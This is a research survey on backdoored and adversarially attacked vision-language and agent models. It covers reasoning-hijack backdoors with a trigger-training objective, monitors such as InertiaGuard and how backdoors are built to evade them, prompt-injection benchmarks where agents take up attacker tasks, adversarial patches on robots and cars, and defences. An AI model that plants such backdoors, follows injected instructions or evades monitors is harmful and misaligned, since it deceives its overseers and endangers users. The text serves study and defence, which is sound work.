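A backdoor attacker chooses an image change and then trains the model to respond to it, rather than searching for a change that misleads an already trained model.

Write θ for the model's parameters, T for the trigger and x ⊕ T for an image that contains it. Let r be a correct chain of reasoning, y the correct answer, ỹ the attacker's answer, and h a few extra sentences that lead from r to ỹ. For a photo of a red traffic light, r would identify the light as red, and h might dismiss the red glow as a reflection and conclude that the light is green. In simplified form, the attacker solves:

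maximise over θ: log p_θ(r, h, ỹ | x ⊕ T, q) + log p_θ(r, y | x, q)

The first term teaches the model to reason correctly and then switch to the wrong answer when the trigger is present. The second preserves its normal behaviour on images without the trigger. Like the joint attack in *TRAP*, this targets both the false step and the answer. But the attacker doesn't have to compute a new perturbation for each image, because the model has learned to respond to the same logo wherever it appears.

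The attacker wants the model to give the wrong answer on images with the trigger, keep its normal accuracy on all others, and produce a chain of reasoning that seems to justify the wrong answer. Testing the model on ordinary images would reveal nothing unusual. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and releases its parameters. Later, the attacker can supply images with the trigger but can't interfere with the software that runs the model. A company that builds an agent on a model downloaded from a stranger would face this threat.

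### Why changing only the answer is easier to notice

*ReShift* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares its backdoor with BadToken, an earlier one that overrides the answer. One test question asked what best describes a pool of water. The BadToken model reasoned that the water looked clean, concluded that it was fresh, and then answered "dirty" without giving a reason. Anyone who read the reasoning would see the contradiction. The ReShift model also found "fresh" plausible at first, but then appeared to reconsider, described the water as murky and concluded that it was dirty. Models without a backdoor also correct themselves partway through their reasoning, so a reader who hadn't seen the photo would have little reason to object.

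A judge model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the reasoning fitted the answer. On A-OKVQA, the unpoisoned model scored 4.03, ReShift 4.01 and BadToken 2.89. ReShift's plausible reasoning did not reduce attack success or accuracy in these tests. ReShift produced the attacker's answer on 97% of images with the trigger, compared with 92% for BadToken. On clean images, ReShift was 87% accurate and the unpoisoned model 86%.

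Truong and Le's *Critical-CoT* likewise describes backdoors that insert false reasoning as much harder to detect than those that change only a word or a choice. However, a contradiction between the reasoning chain and the answer helps detection only if someone compares the two. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) presents a backdoor for text models that keeps the chain correct and changes only the answer, to evade monitors that look for faulty steps.

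The contradiction also helped an automated monitor less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues gave a text model, gpt-oss-120b, each question and chain without the image, and asked whether the conclusion followed from the reasoning. They set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of clean chains triggered it. On A-OKVQA, the monitor caught 58% of BadToken's successful attacks and 52% to 54% of ReShift's, depending on the version. On ScienceQA, it caught 50% of BadToken's and 50% to 56% of ReShift's. It missed many attacks partly because it also gave many clean chains very high suspicion scores, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging most of them excluded many real attacks too.

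### Measuring a change of answer against uncertainty

InertiaGuard compares how much the model's preferred answer changes during a passage with how uncertain the model is about the words in that passage. It doesn't check whether the argument is sound.

Detection starts with the model's answer belief, which is the probability the model gives each option at a given point in the reasoning chain. To measure this, the software cuts the chain at the end of a sentence, adds a phrase that prompts for the final answer, and records the probability of each option letter. It does this before any reasoning, after each sentence and at the final answer. The added phrase doesn't become part of the chain.

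Next, the detector measures the entropy of every token that the model wrote. Entropy describes how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. Entropy is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of one half.

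For two points i and j in the chain, Zhang and colleagues define belief inertia as:

BI(i, j) = H_ij − KL(p_j ‖ p_i)

H_ij is the total entropy of the tokens between the two points. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the later belief p_j and the earlier belief p_i, so it grows as the answer changes more. A low overall value means that the answer changed a lot during text that the model was almost certain to write.

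In this example with invented numbers, a model has to say whether a traffic light is red or green. Over a 20-token passage, its belief goes from 99% red to 99% green, a change of about 4.5 nats. If the model was working something out, each token might have an entropy of 0.4 nats, for a total of 8.0. Subtracting the change in belief gives a belief inertia of 3.5. If the model was writing a reversal it had learned in training, each token might have an entropy of only 0.05 nats, for a total of 1.0 and a belief inertia of −3.5.

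Zhang and colleagues justify the comparison with an idealised argument. Suppose that the belief at point i is the average of the beliefs the model would have at point j, taken over every way the text could continue and weighted by probability. If q is the probability of the text that the model actually wrote, then for every option o:

p_i(o) ≥ q × p_j(o), and so log(p_j(o) / p_i(o)) ≤ −log q

A very probable passage can't change the belief much, because the earlier belief should already have allowed for it. If the model always writes its most probable token, −log q is at most the total entropy, so belief inertia can't be negative. In the example, a total entropy of 1.0 means the learned passage had a probability of at least 37%. The earlier belief in green should then have been at least 36%, but it was 1%. The readout gave the honest answer because it made the model answer before writing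 the turn.

Real models don't meet this condition exactly, even without a backdoor. Clean chains also contain passages with low belief inertia, such as concluding sentences or arithmetic on numbers already taken from the image. InertiaGuard therefore ignores passages that don't depend on the image. To find those that do, it runs the same text again with a black frame in place of the image and looks for tokens whose probabilities change sharply. It then checks every group of consecutive sentences that contains such a token, because the turn and the new answer may be in different sentences. The chain's score is the lowest belief inertia among these groups.

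Finally, InertiaGuard scores 50 chains from clean images and sets its alarm threshold so that about 5% of clean chains would cause a false alarm. It doesn't need examples of the attack or knowledge of the trigger.

Unlike CAD's average scores, the readouts give some evidence that the false step affects the answer. The trigger is in the image from the start, but the answer usually changes only after the model writes the turn. However, the turn often just states the new answer, and in Garcia's tests that was often enough to mislead the smaller models. The timing therefore doesn't show that the argument in the turn persuades the model.

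### Attack success and detection

Zhang and colleagues built the backdoors into Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using training questions from A-OKVQA and ScienceQA. They reproduced ReShift in two versions, one trained only on examples and one with reinforcement learning added. The other two backdoors were BadToken and ReWire, which dismisses the correct answer with a false procedural explanation. They tested each backdoor on 200 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. Two of these, MathVista (mathematical problems with images) and MMMU (questions from many academic subjects), were not used in training.

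An attack counted as a success only if the chain contained the learned turn and ended in the attacker's answer. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | ReShift, examples only | ReShift, with reinforcement learning | BadToken | ReWire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 95.0 | 75.0 | 93.0 | 89.5 |
| ScienceQA | 94.5 | 58.5 | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| MathVista | 69.5 | 30.5 | 56.5 | 43.5 |
| MMMU | 66.0 | 35.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 |

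BadToken's blunt override succeeded about as often as the backdoors that produce a plausible argument, so if corrupting the chain has an advantage here, it is concealment. The figures for ReShift with reinforcement learning are far below the 97% on A-OKVQA and 100% on ScienceQA that Dou and colleagues report. The stricter definition of success may explain some of the gap, but the detector may also have been tested against a weaker attack than the original.

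Zhang and colleagues compared InertiaGuard with 11 other detectors, five of which appear in the next table. First-token entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the first token of its output, and entropy rebound measures the largest rise in uncertainty along the chain. STRIP, an older method, blends the image with other images and checks whether the model stays unusually certain. The text monitor is gpt-oss-120b, and the image monitor is GLM-4.5V, which received the image as well as the question and chain.

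The first number in each cell is the area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked chain gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second is the percentage of successful attacks caught when the target false alarm rate is 5%. Both are averages over the four backdoors.

| Detector | A-OKVQA | ScienceQA | MathVista | MMMU |
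|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 0.723 / 41.2 | 0.733 / 44.6 | 0.758 / 51.0 | 0.721 / 43.1 |
| Entropy rebound | 0.600 / 6.6 | 0.602 / 17.4 | 0.670 / 15.6 | 0.620 / 8.2 |
| STRIP | 0.696 / 35.2 | 0.713 / 37.4 | 0.816 / 43.0 | 0.635 / 27.0 |
| Text monitor | 0.965 / 59.7 | 0.961 / 53.1 | 0.793 / 6.6 | 0.795 / 12.6 |
| Image monitor | 0.992 / 95.1 | 0.979 / 86.0 | 0.911 / 26.8 | 0.939 / 43.8 |
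| InertiaGuard | 0.996 / 99.1 | 0.990 / 95.5 | 0.981 / 90.5 | 0.977 / 88.5 |

InertiaGuard outperforms the image monitor by a large margin on MathVista and MMMU, but only by a small one on A-OKVQA, where the 95% intervals overlap. The averages don't show how much first-token entropy's performance varied. It detected both versions of ReShift well, with areas under the curve between 0.86 and 0.99, but was close to guessing on BadToken and ReWire.

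Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 contained the trigger and led to a successful attack, a detector that caught 95% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of other images would raise about 50 false alarms for each attack it caught.

InertiaGuard also worked against other triggers, including a faint pattern blended over the whole image and an invisible one that differed from image to image. On A-OKVQA, it caught at least 99% of the successful attacks with each trigger. It caught at least 98% on three other models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and 91% on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer model with a built-in reasoning mode.

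Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions, whose known options make the readout easy. For open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues took candidate answers from the chain itself. InertiaGuard still separated hijacked chains from clean ones well overall, but it caught fewer at a low false-alarm rate, especially with BadToken. The study did not test agents, whose outputs, such as a robot's target box or a car's path, are even less like lettered options.

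### How much the uncertainty adds

Removing parts of the detector shows which of its signals matter most. The table gives the average percentage of successful attacks caught, again at a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Version of InertiaGuard | A-OKVQA and ScienceQA | MathVista and MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.2 | 89.5 |
| Without the image-dependence check | 94.1 | 78.9 |
| Without entropy | 92.7 | 75.2 |
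| Checking single sentences only | 70.6 | 56.7 |
| Without the change in belief | 40.9 | 18.7 |

The detector depends mostly on the change in belief. On the two familiar datasets, it caught nearly 93% of attacks without measuring entropy, probably because honest chains there seldom overturned a confident answer. Measuring entropy helped more on the unfamiliar datasets, and it may help even more with models that often revise their answers, since a large change in belief would then be weaker evidence of an attack.

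The two teams disagree about what happens to entropy when the chain turns. Dou and colleagues report a sharp rise, which they rewarded during ReShift's training. Zhang and colleagues found that entropy rose when an honest model reconsidered but fell when a hijacked one turned. The weaker reproduction of ReShift could explain the disagreement. The teams also measured entropy at different points in the chain. Dou and colleagues looked at a sudden rise near the end, while Zhang and colleagues lined up the chains at the point where belief in the attacker's answer grew most. The disagreement matters because a turn with high entropy would have higher belief inertia, which would make it look more like honest reasoning.

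Zhang and colleagues also tested five attacks designed with knowledge of InertiaGuard, all on A-OKVQA. These attacks succeeded 80% to 98.5% of the time, and InertiaGuard caught 78% to 97% of the successes. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.856 to 0.993. In the hardest case for InertiaGuard, about 17% of the images with the trigger produced the attacker's answer without an alarm, compared with less than 1% for either ordinary version of ReShift on the same dataset. The researchers don't report these tests on MathVista or MMMU, where InertiaGuard was already weaker.

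### Who can run the detector

InertiaGuard needs the full chain of thought and the model's probabilities for each token. The operator must also be able to cut the chain, insert the request for an answer, and process the same text again with a black image. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can do this. The checks added 0.81 seconds to an average generation time of 4.91 seconds and needed no extra graphics processors, whereas the text monitor needed two extra and the image monitor four. Comparing the plan with the user's instruction would require less access, but it wouldn't help with a question about the colour of a light, because the question doesn't indicate which answer is right.

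An ordinary user of a hosted model usually lacks this access. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, its API does not return the text of the reasoning. An example in Anthropic's *Extended thinking* shows the API returning a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is not enough to measure the entropy of the original tokens. For some accounts and models, Anthropic rejects requests that change the messages before an earlier block of reasoning, so a user couldn't swap the image and keep the same chain of reasoning. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation listed token probabilities as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models that Microsoft hosts.

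The company that hosts a model could run the detector for its users, but they would have to trust the company's results, and Dou and colleagues count a malicious service provider among the possible attackers.

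## How success is measured at the step and at the outcome

Zhang and colleagues' backdoor tests counted an attack as successful only when both the step and the answer were false. Most of the other studies checked only one thing, which usually differed between studies. The table lists what each case counted, the denominator of its rate, and one typical figure.

| Case | What counted as success | Share of | Typical figure |
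|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-reasoning attack | Any wrong or missing answer | Questions the model had answered correctly | 97% (MiniGPT4-7B, A-OKVQA) |
| TRAP, plan | A false plan at least once in a run | Physical trials | 13 of 15 |
| TRAP, outcome | The robot completes the attacker's task | All runs | 76% (GraspVLA, simulation) |
| CAD | A lower benchmark or driving score | No rate, only average scores | Driving score down 19% |
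| *Semantic Router* | Output text that matches the target exactly | Test images | 62% (driving) |
| False captions | An answer or final page state that meets the attacker's goal | Tasks that the best agent completed without an attack | 31% (GPT-4o, open captioner) |
| AEIA-MN | The agent stops sooner than usual or taps the notification | All tasks | 72% (GPT-4o on M3A, both attacks) |
| HAM3 | The team fails the task | Tasks the team solved without an attack | 72% (ReAct, chain of thought) |
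| ReShift backdoor | The learned turn, followed by the attacker's answer | Questions with the trigger | 95% (A-OKVQA) |

Ranking these percentages makes no sense, because even the two 72% figures measure different things. In the phone tests, GPT-4o's completion rate fell by only 41 percentage points. In HAM3, the 72% covers only the tasks that the teams could solve without the attack, about 60% of the total, so the attack caused failures on roughly 43% of all tasks.

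Some criteria are also much easier to meet by chance than others. A model that guesses among four possible answers is wrong 75% of the time, so if any wrong answer counts as a success, an attack that only confuses the model scores well. A robot, however, seldom fetches the attacker's object by accident, as TRAP found with random-noise patches.

Attack success rates also depend on the victim's abilities, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is harder to attack. TRAP succeeded in 76% of runs on GraspVLA and 48% on MolmoAct. In Huang and colleagues' tests without an attack, GraspVLA completed 94% of tasks and MolmoAct only 50%. If the tasks in the two sets of tests were about equally hard, MolmoAct carried out the attacker's task nearly as often as it completed an ordinary one.

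The scoring rule alone can greatly change the measured attack success rate. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded runs of tool-using agents in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when the agent only had to use the attacker's chosen tool, and 1.2% when it also had to give the tool the details the attacker wanted, such as which account to pay.

### Corruption, follow-through and completion

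Researchers need to separate three quantities to compare an attack on a step with an attack on the output. The corruption rate c is the share of trials in which the attack produces the false step. The follow-through rate f is the share of those trials that end in the attacker's outcome. The completion rate s is the share of all trials that end in that outcome.

Sometimes the attacker succeeds without the false step. An altered photo may mislead a web agent directly, for example, even though the caption is correct. If g is the success rate among trials without the false step, then:

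s = c × f + (1 − c) × g

Now let d be the success rate of an attack aimed directly at the output, by an attacker with the same access and budget. Attacking the step is better if s is greater than d. When the attacker almost never succeeds without the false step, g is close to zero and the condition becomes:

c × f > d

An attack on an intermediate step succeeds more often than a direct attack only if f > d / c, where c is the share of trials in which the attack plants the false step, f is the share of those false steps that lead to the attacker's goal, and d is the success rate of the direct attack. If c is 90% and d is 30%, more than a third of the false steps must lead to the goal. Since c can't exceed 1, f must also be greater than d. If a direct attack works 40% of the time and only 35% of false steps lead to the goal, the attack on the step does worse even if it plants the false step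 in every trial.

In 13 of TRAP's 15 physical trials with the uncovered patch, the plan was false at least once, a corruption rate of 87%. The robot completed the attacker's task in 5 trials, a follow-through rate of 5/13, or 38%. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of 5/15, so this attack would beat any direct attack that succeeds less than a third of the time.

Fifteen trials leave a lot of doubt about that third. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion when there are few trials, is:

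[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 1/3, n = 15 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 58%. The interval for the follow-through rate is about as wide, from 18% to 64%. Huang and colleagues report results for the action-only attack only in simulation, where it never succeeded on GraspVLA. If it also failed on a real table, attacking the plan would probably be better there.

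The values of c and f also depend on what counts as a corrupted step. A run counted as hijacked if it contained at least one false plan, even if all its other plans were correct. A stricter rule, such as requiring most of the plans in a run to be false, would lower c and raise f. Their product would still be 5/15 if all five completed runs met the stricter rule.

Wu and colleagues' tests of web agents show why g can't always be ignored. The altered photo corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions and the attack succeeded 19% of the time, which suggests a follow-through rate of 50%. But the same attack succeeded 10% of the time when the agent had only the screenshot and no caption. If it also worked 10% of the time when the caption was correct, those cases would account for about 6 of the 19 percentage points, and the follow-through rate would be only 34%.

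### Several decisions in a row

The border that Li and colleagues computed worked on 62% of driving test images. Suppose the attacker needs five such decisions in a row and each one is an independent trial. The chance that all five succeed is:

0.62⁵ ≈ 0.09

The attack would therefore work on about 9% of journeys. The decisions are stateless but not independent, because they share the same border, camera and road.

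The chance of five successes in a row can be higher than 9% if the steps are not independent. Success varied widely between the driving sequences, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to differences in lighting and background. Suppose the border worked 94% of the time on half of all roads and 30% of the time on the other half. The average would still be 62%, but the border would work five times in a row on 73% of journeys on the first kind of road and almost never on the second, or about 37% of journeys overall. In an agent with memory, an early false decision might also make the next one more likely.

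Dependence can also lower the success rate of the full sequence. If the border worked 77.5% of the time in four of the five scenes and never in the fifth, the average would still be 62%, but the full sequence would never succeed. With an average of 62%, the full sequence could succeed anywhere from 0% to 62% of the time, since it can't succeed more often than its least reliable decision.

An attacker who needs only one false decision out of five is much more likely to succeed. If the decisions are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.38⁵, or about 99%. This is one reason to be cautious about rates that count a corruption "at least once", such as TRAP's 13 of 15.

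### Benchmarks that score starting and finishing separately

Several benchmarks for web and computer-use agents report both whether an agent started the attacker's task and whether it finished. They mostly test prompt injection, so their first measurement comes after the agent has taken a step towards the attacker's goal. A false caption would appear before that step.

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, planted instructions in posts and comments on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for managing software projects. A judge model decided whether the agent had abandoned the user's task, and fixed rules checked whether the final state of the site met the attacker's goal. Agents started the attacker's task in 16% to 86% of cases but finished it in 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 started it in 72 of 84 cases and finished it in 14 of those (19%). Claude Sonnet 3.5 started it in 49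 and finished it in 5 (10%).

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". The agents often clicked the wrong thing or returned to the user's task. Later papers don't always distinguish the two rates. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), for example, cites the range of 16% to 86% simply as attack success.

The rates at which agents start and finish the attacker's task can rank attacks in opposite orders. When the attacker hid the instruction in a link, o1 started the task in 98% of cases and finished it in 10%. When the instruction was in plain text, o1 started in 74% of cases and finished in 24%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the same pattern, starting in 81% of cases with the link and 26% with plain text, but finishing in 0% and 7%. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude, which worked from screenshots, may not have seen the whole link. Each kind of attack had only 42 cases,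 so the differences in finishing come from a handful of tasks.

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents that use both websites and a desktop computer. The table gives the percentage of their 864 examples in which each agent attempted the attacker's task and the percentage in which it succeeded. The last column is the success rate divided by the attempt rate.

| Agent | Attempted | Completed | Completed, as a share of attempted |
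|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 66.2 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4 | 31.2 | 42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4 | 42.9 | 67 |
| OpenAI's Operator, user approves everything | 47.8 | 30.9 | 65 |
| OpenAI's Operator, user stops the attack when asked | 14.1 | 7.6 | 54 |

Liao and colleagues ran each example three times and counted it as a success if any run succeeded. If the runs were independent, an attack that worked in 30% of single runs would therefore succeed on about 66% of examples. For the same reason, the last column is only a rough follow-through rate.

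Whether agents completed an attack they had started depended heavily on how difficult the attacker's goal was. On a forum site, GPT-4o tried to leak private files in 88% of examples but never succeeded, because the task took too many steps. When the goal was simpler tampering, such as deleting a file, it tried in 95% and succeeded in 90%.

In a later test by Liao and colleagues, more capable agents were more likely to complete the attacker's task once they took it up. The agents began from the user's request instead of the page with the injection. The test used 50 tasks on which earlier attacks had worked especially well, so the rates are higher than they would be on typical tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attacker's task in 25 runs, tried and failed in 7, and never reached the injection in 15. Claude Opus 4.5 completed it in 38 of 46 runs and tried and failed in only one. Claude Opus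 4.6 recognised the injection in 25 runs and completed the attacker's task in the other 25. Among runs in which the agent took up the attacker's task, completion rose from 78% to 97% and then 100%. Because the newer agents almost never failed at the task once they took it up, their safety depended on not taking it up. Opus 5, a newer model, was much better at this in Anthropic's own browser tests.

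On the same 50 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 50% to 100% when the agent started on the page with the injection, so the result depends heavily on whether the agent encounters the attack at all.

Benchmarks from 2026 continue to separate the two measurements. In *LivePI* (2026), a judge model decides separately whether the agent took concrete steps towards following the attacker's instruction and whether it achieved the malicious goal. For *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges scored 14,560 runs of an agent framework. They nearly agreed on full success, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but one found partial success in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%. It seems harder to define when an agent has started a task than when it has finished, so estimates of how often attacks corrupt an agent's steps may be less reliable than estimates of how often they succeed fully.

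Some tests require more than completing the attacker's task. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attackers had to make an agent carry out a harmful action and meet set criteria for concealing it. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *SIR* (2026) uses the term "joint success" for runs in which the agent completes both the attacker's task and the user's. Such an attack could be harder to notice because the user still gets the result they asked for.

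### When probabilities move but decisions don't

An attack can make a false decision more probable without changing the model's final decision. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, measured this in Jev, a commercial model that picks one action from a fixed list and outputs a probability for each action, but doesn't write text. Their study used no images. In each of 510 cases, the model received a user's request and a tool result containing the attacker's instruction.

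The attack raised the probability of the attacker's action by 4.3 percentage points on average, but Jev picked that action in only 9 cases, or 1.8%. Adding a familiar phrase that tells a model to ignore its earlier instructions weakened the attack. The average rise was then 0.9 points, and the attack never succeeded.

If a model always picks its most probable action, an attack changes the decision only if it makes the attacker's action more probable than the safe one. Suppose the safe action starts at 80% and the attacker's at 10%, and the attack moves probability directly from one to the other. It then has to move more than 35 points to change the decision. A model that samples actions in proportion to their probabilities has no such threshold, so an average rise of 4.3 points in the probability of the attacker's action would mean an average of 4.3 more false decisions in every 100.

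Wu and Lim then let the attacker revise the text 24 times per case, guided by the probabilities that Jev reported. On average, the highest probability found for the attacker's action rose from 4.3% to 8.4%. The number of successes rose from 9 to only 18, or 3.5% of cases. An attack counted as a success only if the final text worked in at least three of five fresh calls, so one lucky result during the search wasn't enough.

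The size of the initial gap largely determined which attacks worked. The attack succeeded in all 13 cases with a gap of 10 points or less. With a wider gap, it succeeded in 4 of 29 cases when the attacker's text made up most of the tool result, and in 1 of 468 when the text was embedded in a longer result. Wu and Lim looked for this pattern after the experiment. Of the 18 successes, 14 involved the same attacker goal, dispatching emergency services. The 95% interval for the final success rate, which allows for such clustering, is 0% to 10%.

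The study measures only the corruption rate, because it stops when Jev selects an action and doesn't check whether the action could be completed. It also covers one version of one model. Still, many image attacks on multimodal models maximise the probability of a chosen output, and raising that probability doesn't necessarily change more decisions.

### What a sound comparison needs

For a fair comparison, both attackers need the same access. HAM3 did not meet this condition, because its reasoning attacks could write inside the system while its image attacks could not. For a patch on a table, equal access means the same patch size, the same knowledge of the model and the same recorded scenes. Both attackers should also have the same budget, including search steps, queries and tuning effort. If one attacker gets 200 attempts and the other gets one, the comparison mostly measures the effect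 of the extra attempts.

The direct attack must aim for the same final outcome as the step attack and have a fair chance of reaching it. TRAP includes a direct baseline, but that baseline's search may not have been able to change the movement by changing the plan. A stronger baseline would score only the final action and let the search change the reasoning in any way that helps. If that attack found the same false plan, the step attack's advantage would come from an easier search rather than from a different weakness in the model.

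Researchers also need to change the step alone, as the DeepThinkVLA studies did by rewriting the reasoning and leaving the image unchanged. The reverse test is also needed, keeping the altered image and restoring the correct step. If the attack still works, the image must be affecting the outcome other than through that step. A third test should replace the step with harmless but unusual text, because any replacement might disrupt the model.

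Researchers need to measure failure rates without an attack for both the user's task and the attacker's. A robot that drops a carrot in a third of ordinary runs will also drop it in many attacked ones. Inaction can also distort the results. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), the success rate of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 was zero with its default instructions, but the model often put off financial actions because the request was too vague. The researchers therefore told it to act without asking for clarification, so that hesitation would not look like resistance to the attack.

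Finally, the comparison needs far more than 15 trials. A confidence interval of about ten percentage points either side of one third takes roughly 85 independent trials. Researchers would need about 170 trials of each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 33% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Those trials should cover many patches and tasks, because 170 runs with one patch would show only how well that patch works.

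## Defences that check the steps

A defence can act at several points in an attack on a step. Cleaning the camera image lowers the corruption rate, because fewer attacks produce a false step. Checking the plan lowers the follow-through rate, because fewer false steps reach the motors or the mouse. The software around the model can also limit what a false step changes.

How well these defences work depends on whether the attacker knows about them. DeAction, the action checker for web agents, lost most of its effect on one kind of agent once the attacker adapted to it. Few of the defences in this section have been tested against attackers who adapt to them.

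### Cleaning the image

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* reports the most direct test for driving. It evaluates eight countermeasures against CAD on three models: Dolphins, DriveLM (which also answers questions about road scenes) and LMDrive (which drove in the closed-loop simulator).

JPEG compression, median smoothing and total variation minimisation all simplify the image to try to destroy the perturbation. Purification uses a trained network to remove it. A detector uses reduced colour depth to look for altered images. The other three countermeasures do not alter the image. They are an output filter that replaces extreme manoeuvres with gentler ones, a prompt instructing the model to keep its perception, prediction and plan consistent, and a prompt stressing safety.

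| Condition | Dolphins | DriveLM | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 44.88 | 53.55 | 49.29 |
| CAD, no defence | 34.67 | 46.32 | 39.99 |
| JPEG compression | 31.80 | 44.76 | 42.35 |
| Total variation minimisation | 26.05 | 44.24 | 43.33 |
| Median smoothing | 34.95 | 47.90 | 46.62 |
| Detector | 35.17 | 47.92 | 45.28 |
| Purification | 39.61 | 46.74 | 47.47 |
| Output filter | 35.21 | 48.03 | 41.38 |
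| Prompt about consistency | 35.28 | 46.86 | 42.00 |
| Prompt about safety | 35.60 | 46.75 | 44.53 |

Purification recovered about 48% of the lost score on Dolphins and 80% on LMDrive, but only 6% on DriveLM. On Dolphins it was the only countermeasure that clearly helped. The others raised the score by less than a point or not at all, and the score without any defence varied by about a point between runs.

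JPEG compression and total variation minimisation made Dolphins perform worse than it did with no defence. Lu Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of image information that the model needed. The same two methods helped LMDrive, so a defence that works on one driving model may harm another.

The detector's scores are optimistic because the researchers replaced each image it caught with the clean original, which a car on the road wouldn't have. If the caught images were typical, the share of the lost score recovered this way should equal the share of images caught, which gives rough estimates of 5% on Dolphins, 22% on DriveLM and 57% on LMDrive.

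The consistency prompt targets the false chain of reasoning that CAD is designed to induce, but it recovered only 6% to 22% of the loss. This would be expected if the perturbation corrupts the model's perception, since a model that wrongly sees a green light can still reason consistently from it. The safety prompt did better on LMDrive, recovering 49%, though it may just have made the car more cautious. The main comparison doesn't include scores for the same prompt without an attack, which would help show whether it did.

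The attack's settings stayed the same throughout, so none of the eight countermeasures was tested against an attacker who knew about it. An attacker who knew about the purifier could include it in the search for a perturbation that still works after purification.

### Retraining the part that sees

Purification adds a stage in front of the model. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrained the image encoder of a robot model instead, so that a patch in the scene would change its output less. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the retrained one, v a clean image and v ⊕ δ the same image with a patch, they solve:

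minimise over E: α‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + (1 − α)‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term keeps the encoding of clean images as it was. The second pulls the encoding of a patched image towards that of its clean version, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The rest of the robot model needs no retraining, because it receives nearly the same encodings as before. Training uses patches from every stage of an attack's search, and the search restarts periodically so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist just one pattern.

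Xu and colleagues tested the defence on OpenVLA in the four groups of LIBERO tasks, using three untargeted attacks. EDPA supplied the training patches, while UADA and UPA are older and are aimed at the robot's actions. The table gives failure rates in per cent, averaged over the four groups.

| Scene | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random-noise patch | 46.7 | 27.2 |
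| EDPA | 100.0 | 65.8 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |

Retraining reduces performance on clean scenes only slightly, and the protection extends to attacks not used in training. But the protection is far from complete and varies a lot with the task. With an EDPA patch in view, the retrained robot failed 39% of the time on tasks that test spatial relations and 91% on the longest tasks. A long task gives the patch more chances to cause an error that the robot can't undo.

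An attacker who knew about the retraining would compute a new patch on the retrained encoder. It isn't clear from the main results whether Xu and colleagues did this, so the retrained encoder's figures may be too favourable. The main results also don't include a targeted attack like TRAP, which has to produce a particular false plan.

A second camera may also help. EDPA raised the average failure rate by 75 percentage points on OpenVLA, but by 62 on OpenVLA-OFT and 31 on π₀, two robot models that also use a wrist camera. The increases were smaller even though EDPA used a separate patch for each camera. The models differ in other ways too, and Xu and colleagues suspect that π₀ benefited from wrist-camera images in its original training.

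### Comparing the plan with the instruction

TRAP makes a robot plan to pick up the knife when the user has asked for the carrot. Huang and colleagues built a detector that looks for this mismatch before the robot moves. It takes a different form for each kind of plan:

- For GraspVLA's boxes, a separate object detector finds the object named in the instruction, and the software compares its box with the robot's.
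- For MolmoAct's paths, the same kind of detector finds the object, and the software checks whether the planned path is consistent with its position.
- For InstructVLA's subtasks, a small text encoder measures how similar the subtask and the instruction are in meaning.

They compared these checks with GPT-5, which is slower but reasons better. The table gives the percentages of benign cases accepted and attacks rejected.

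| Plan | Benign accepted | Attacks rejected | Benign accepted, GPT-5 | Attacks rejected, GPT-5 | Time for the small check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 87.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 93.8 | 202 ms |
| Paths | 77.0 | 87.4 | 82.8 | 79.4 | 114 ms |
| Subtasks | 86.1 | 91.9 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 3 ms |

The checks reject most attacks, but they also reject between 13% and 23% of normal behaviour. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that one run in 100 is an attack. With the figures for boxes, the share of alarms that are real is:

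(0.01 × 0.925) / (0.01 × 0.925 + 0.99 × 0.13) ≈ 0.07

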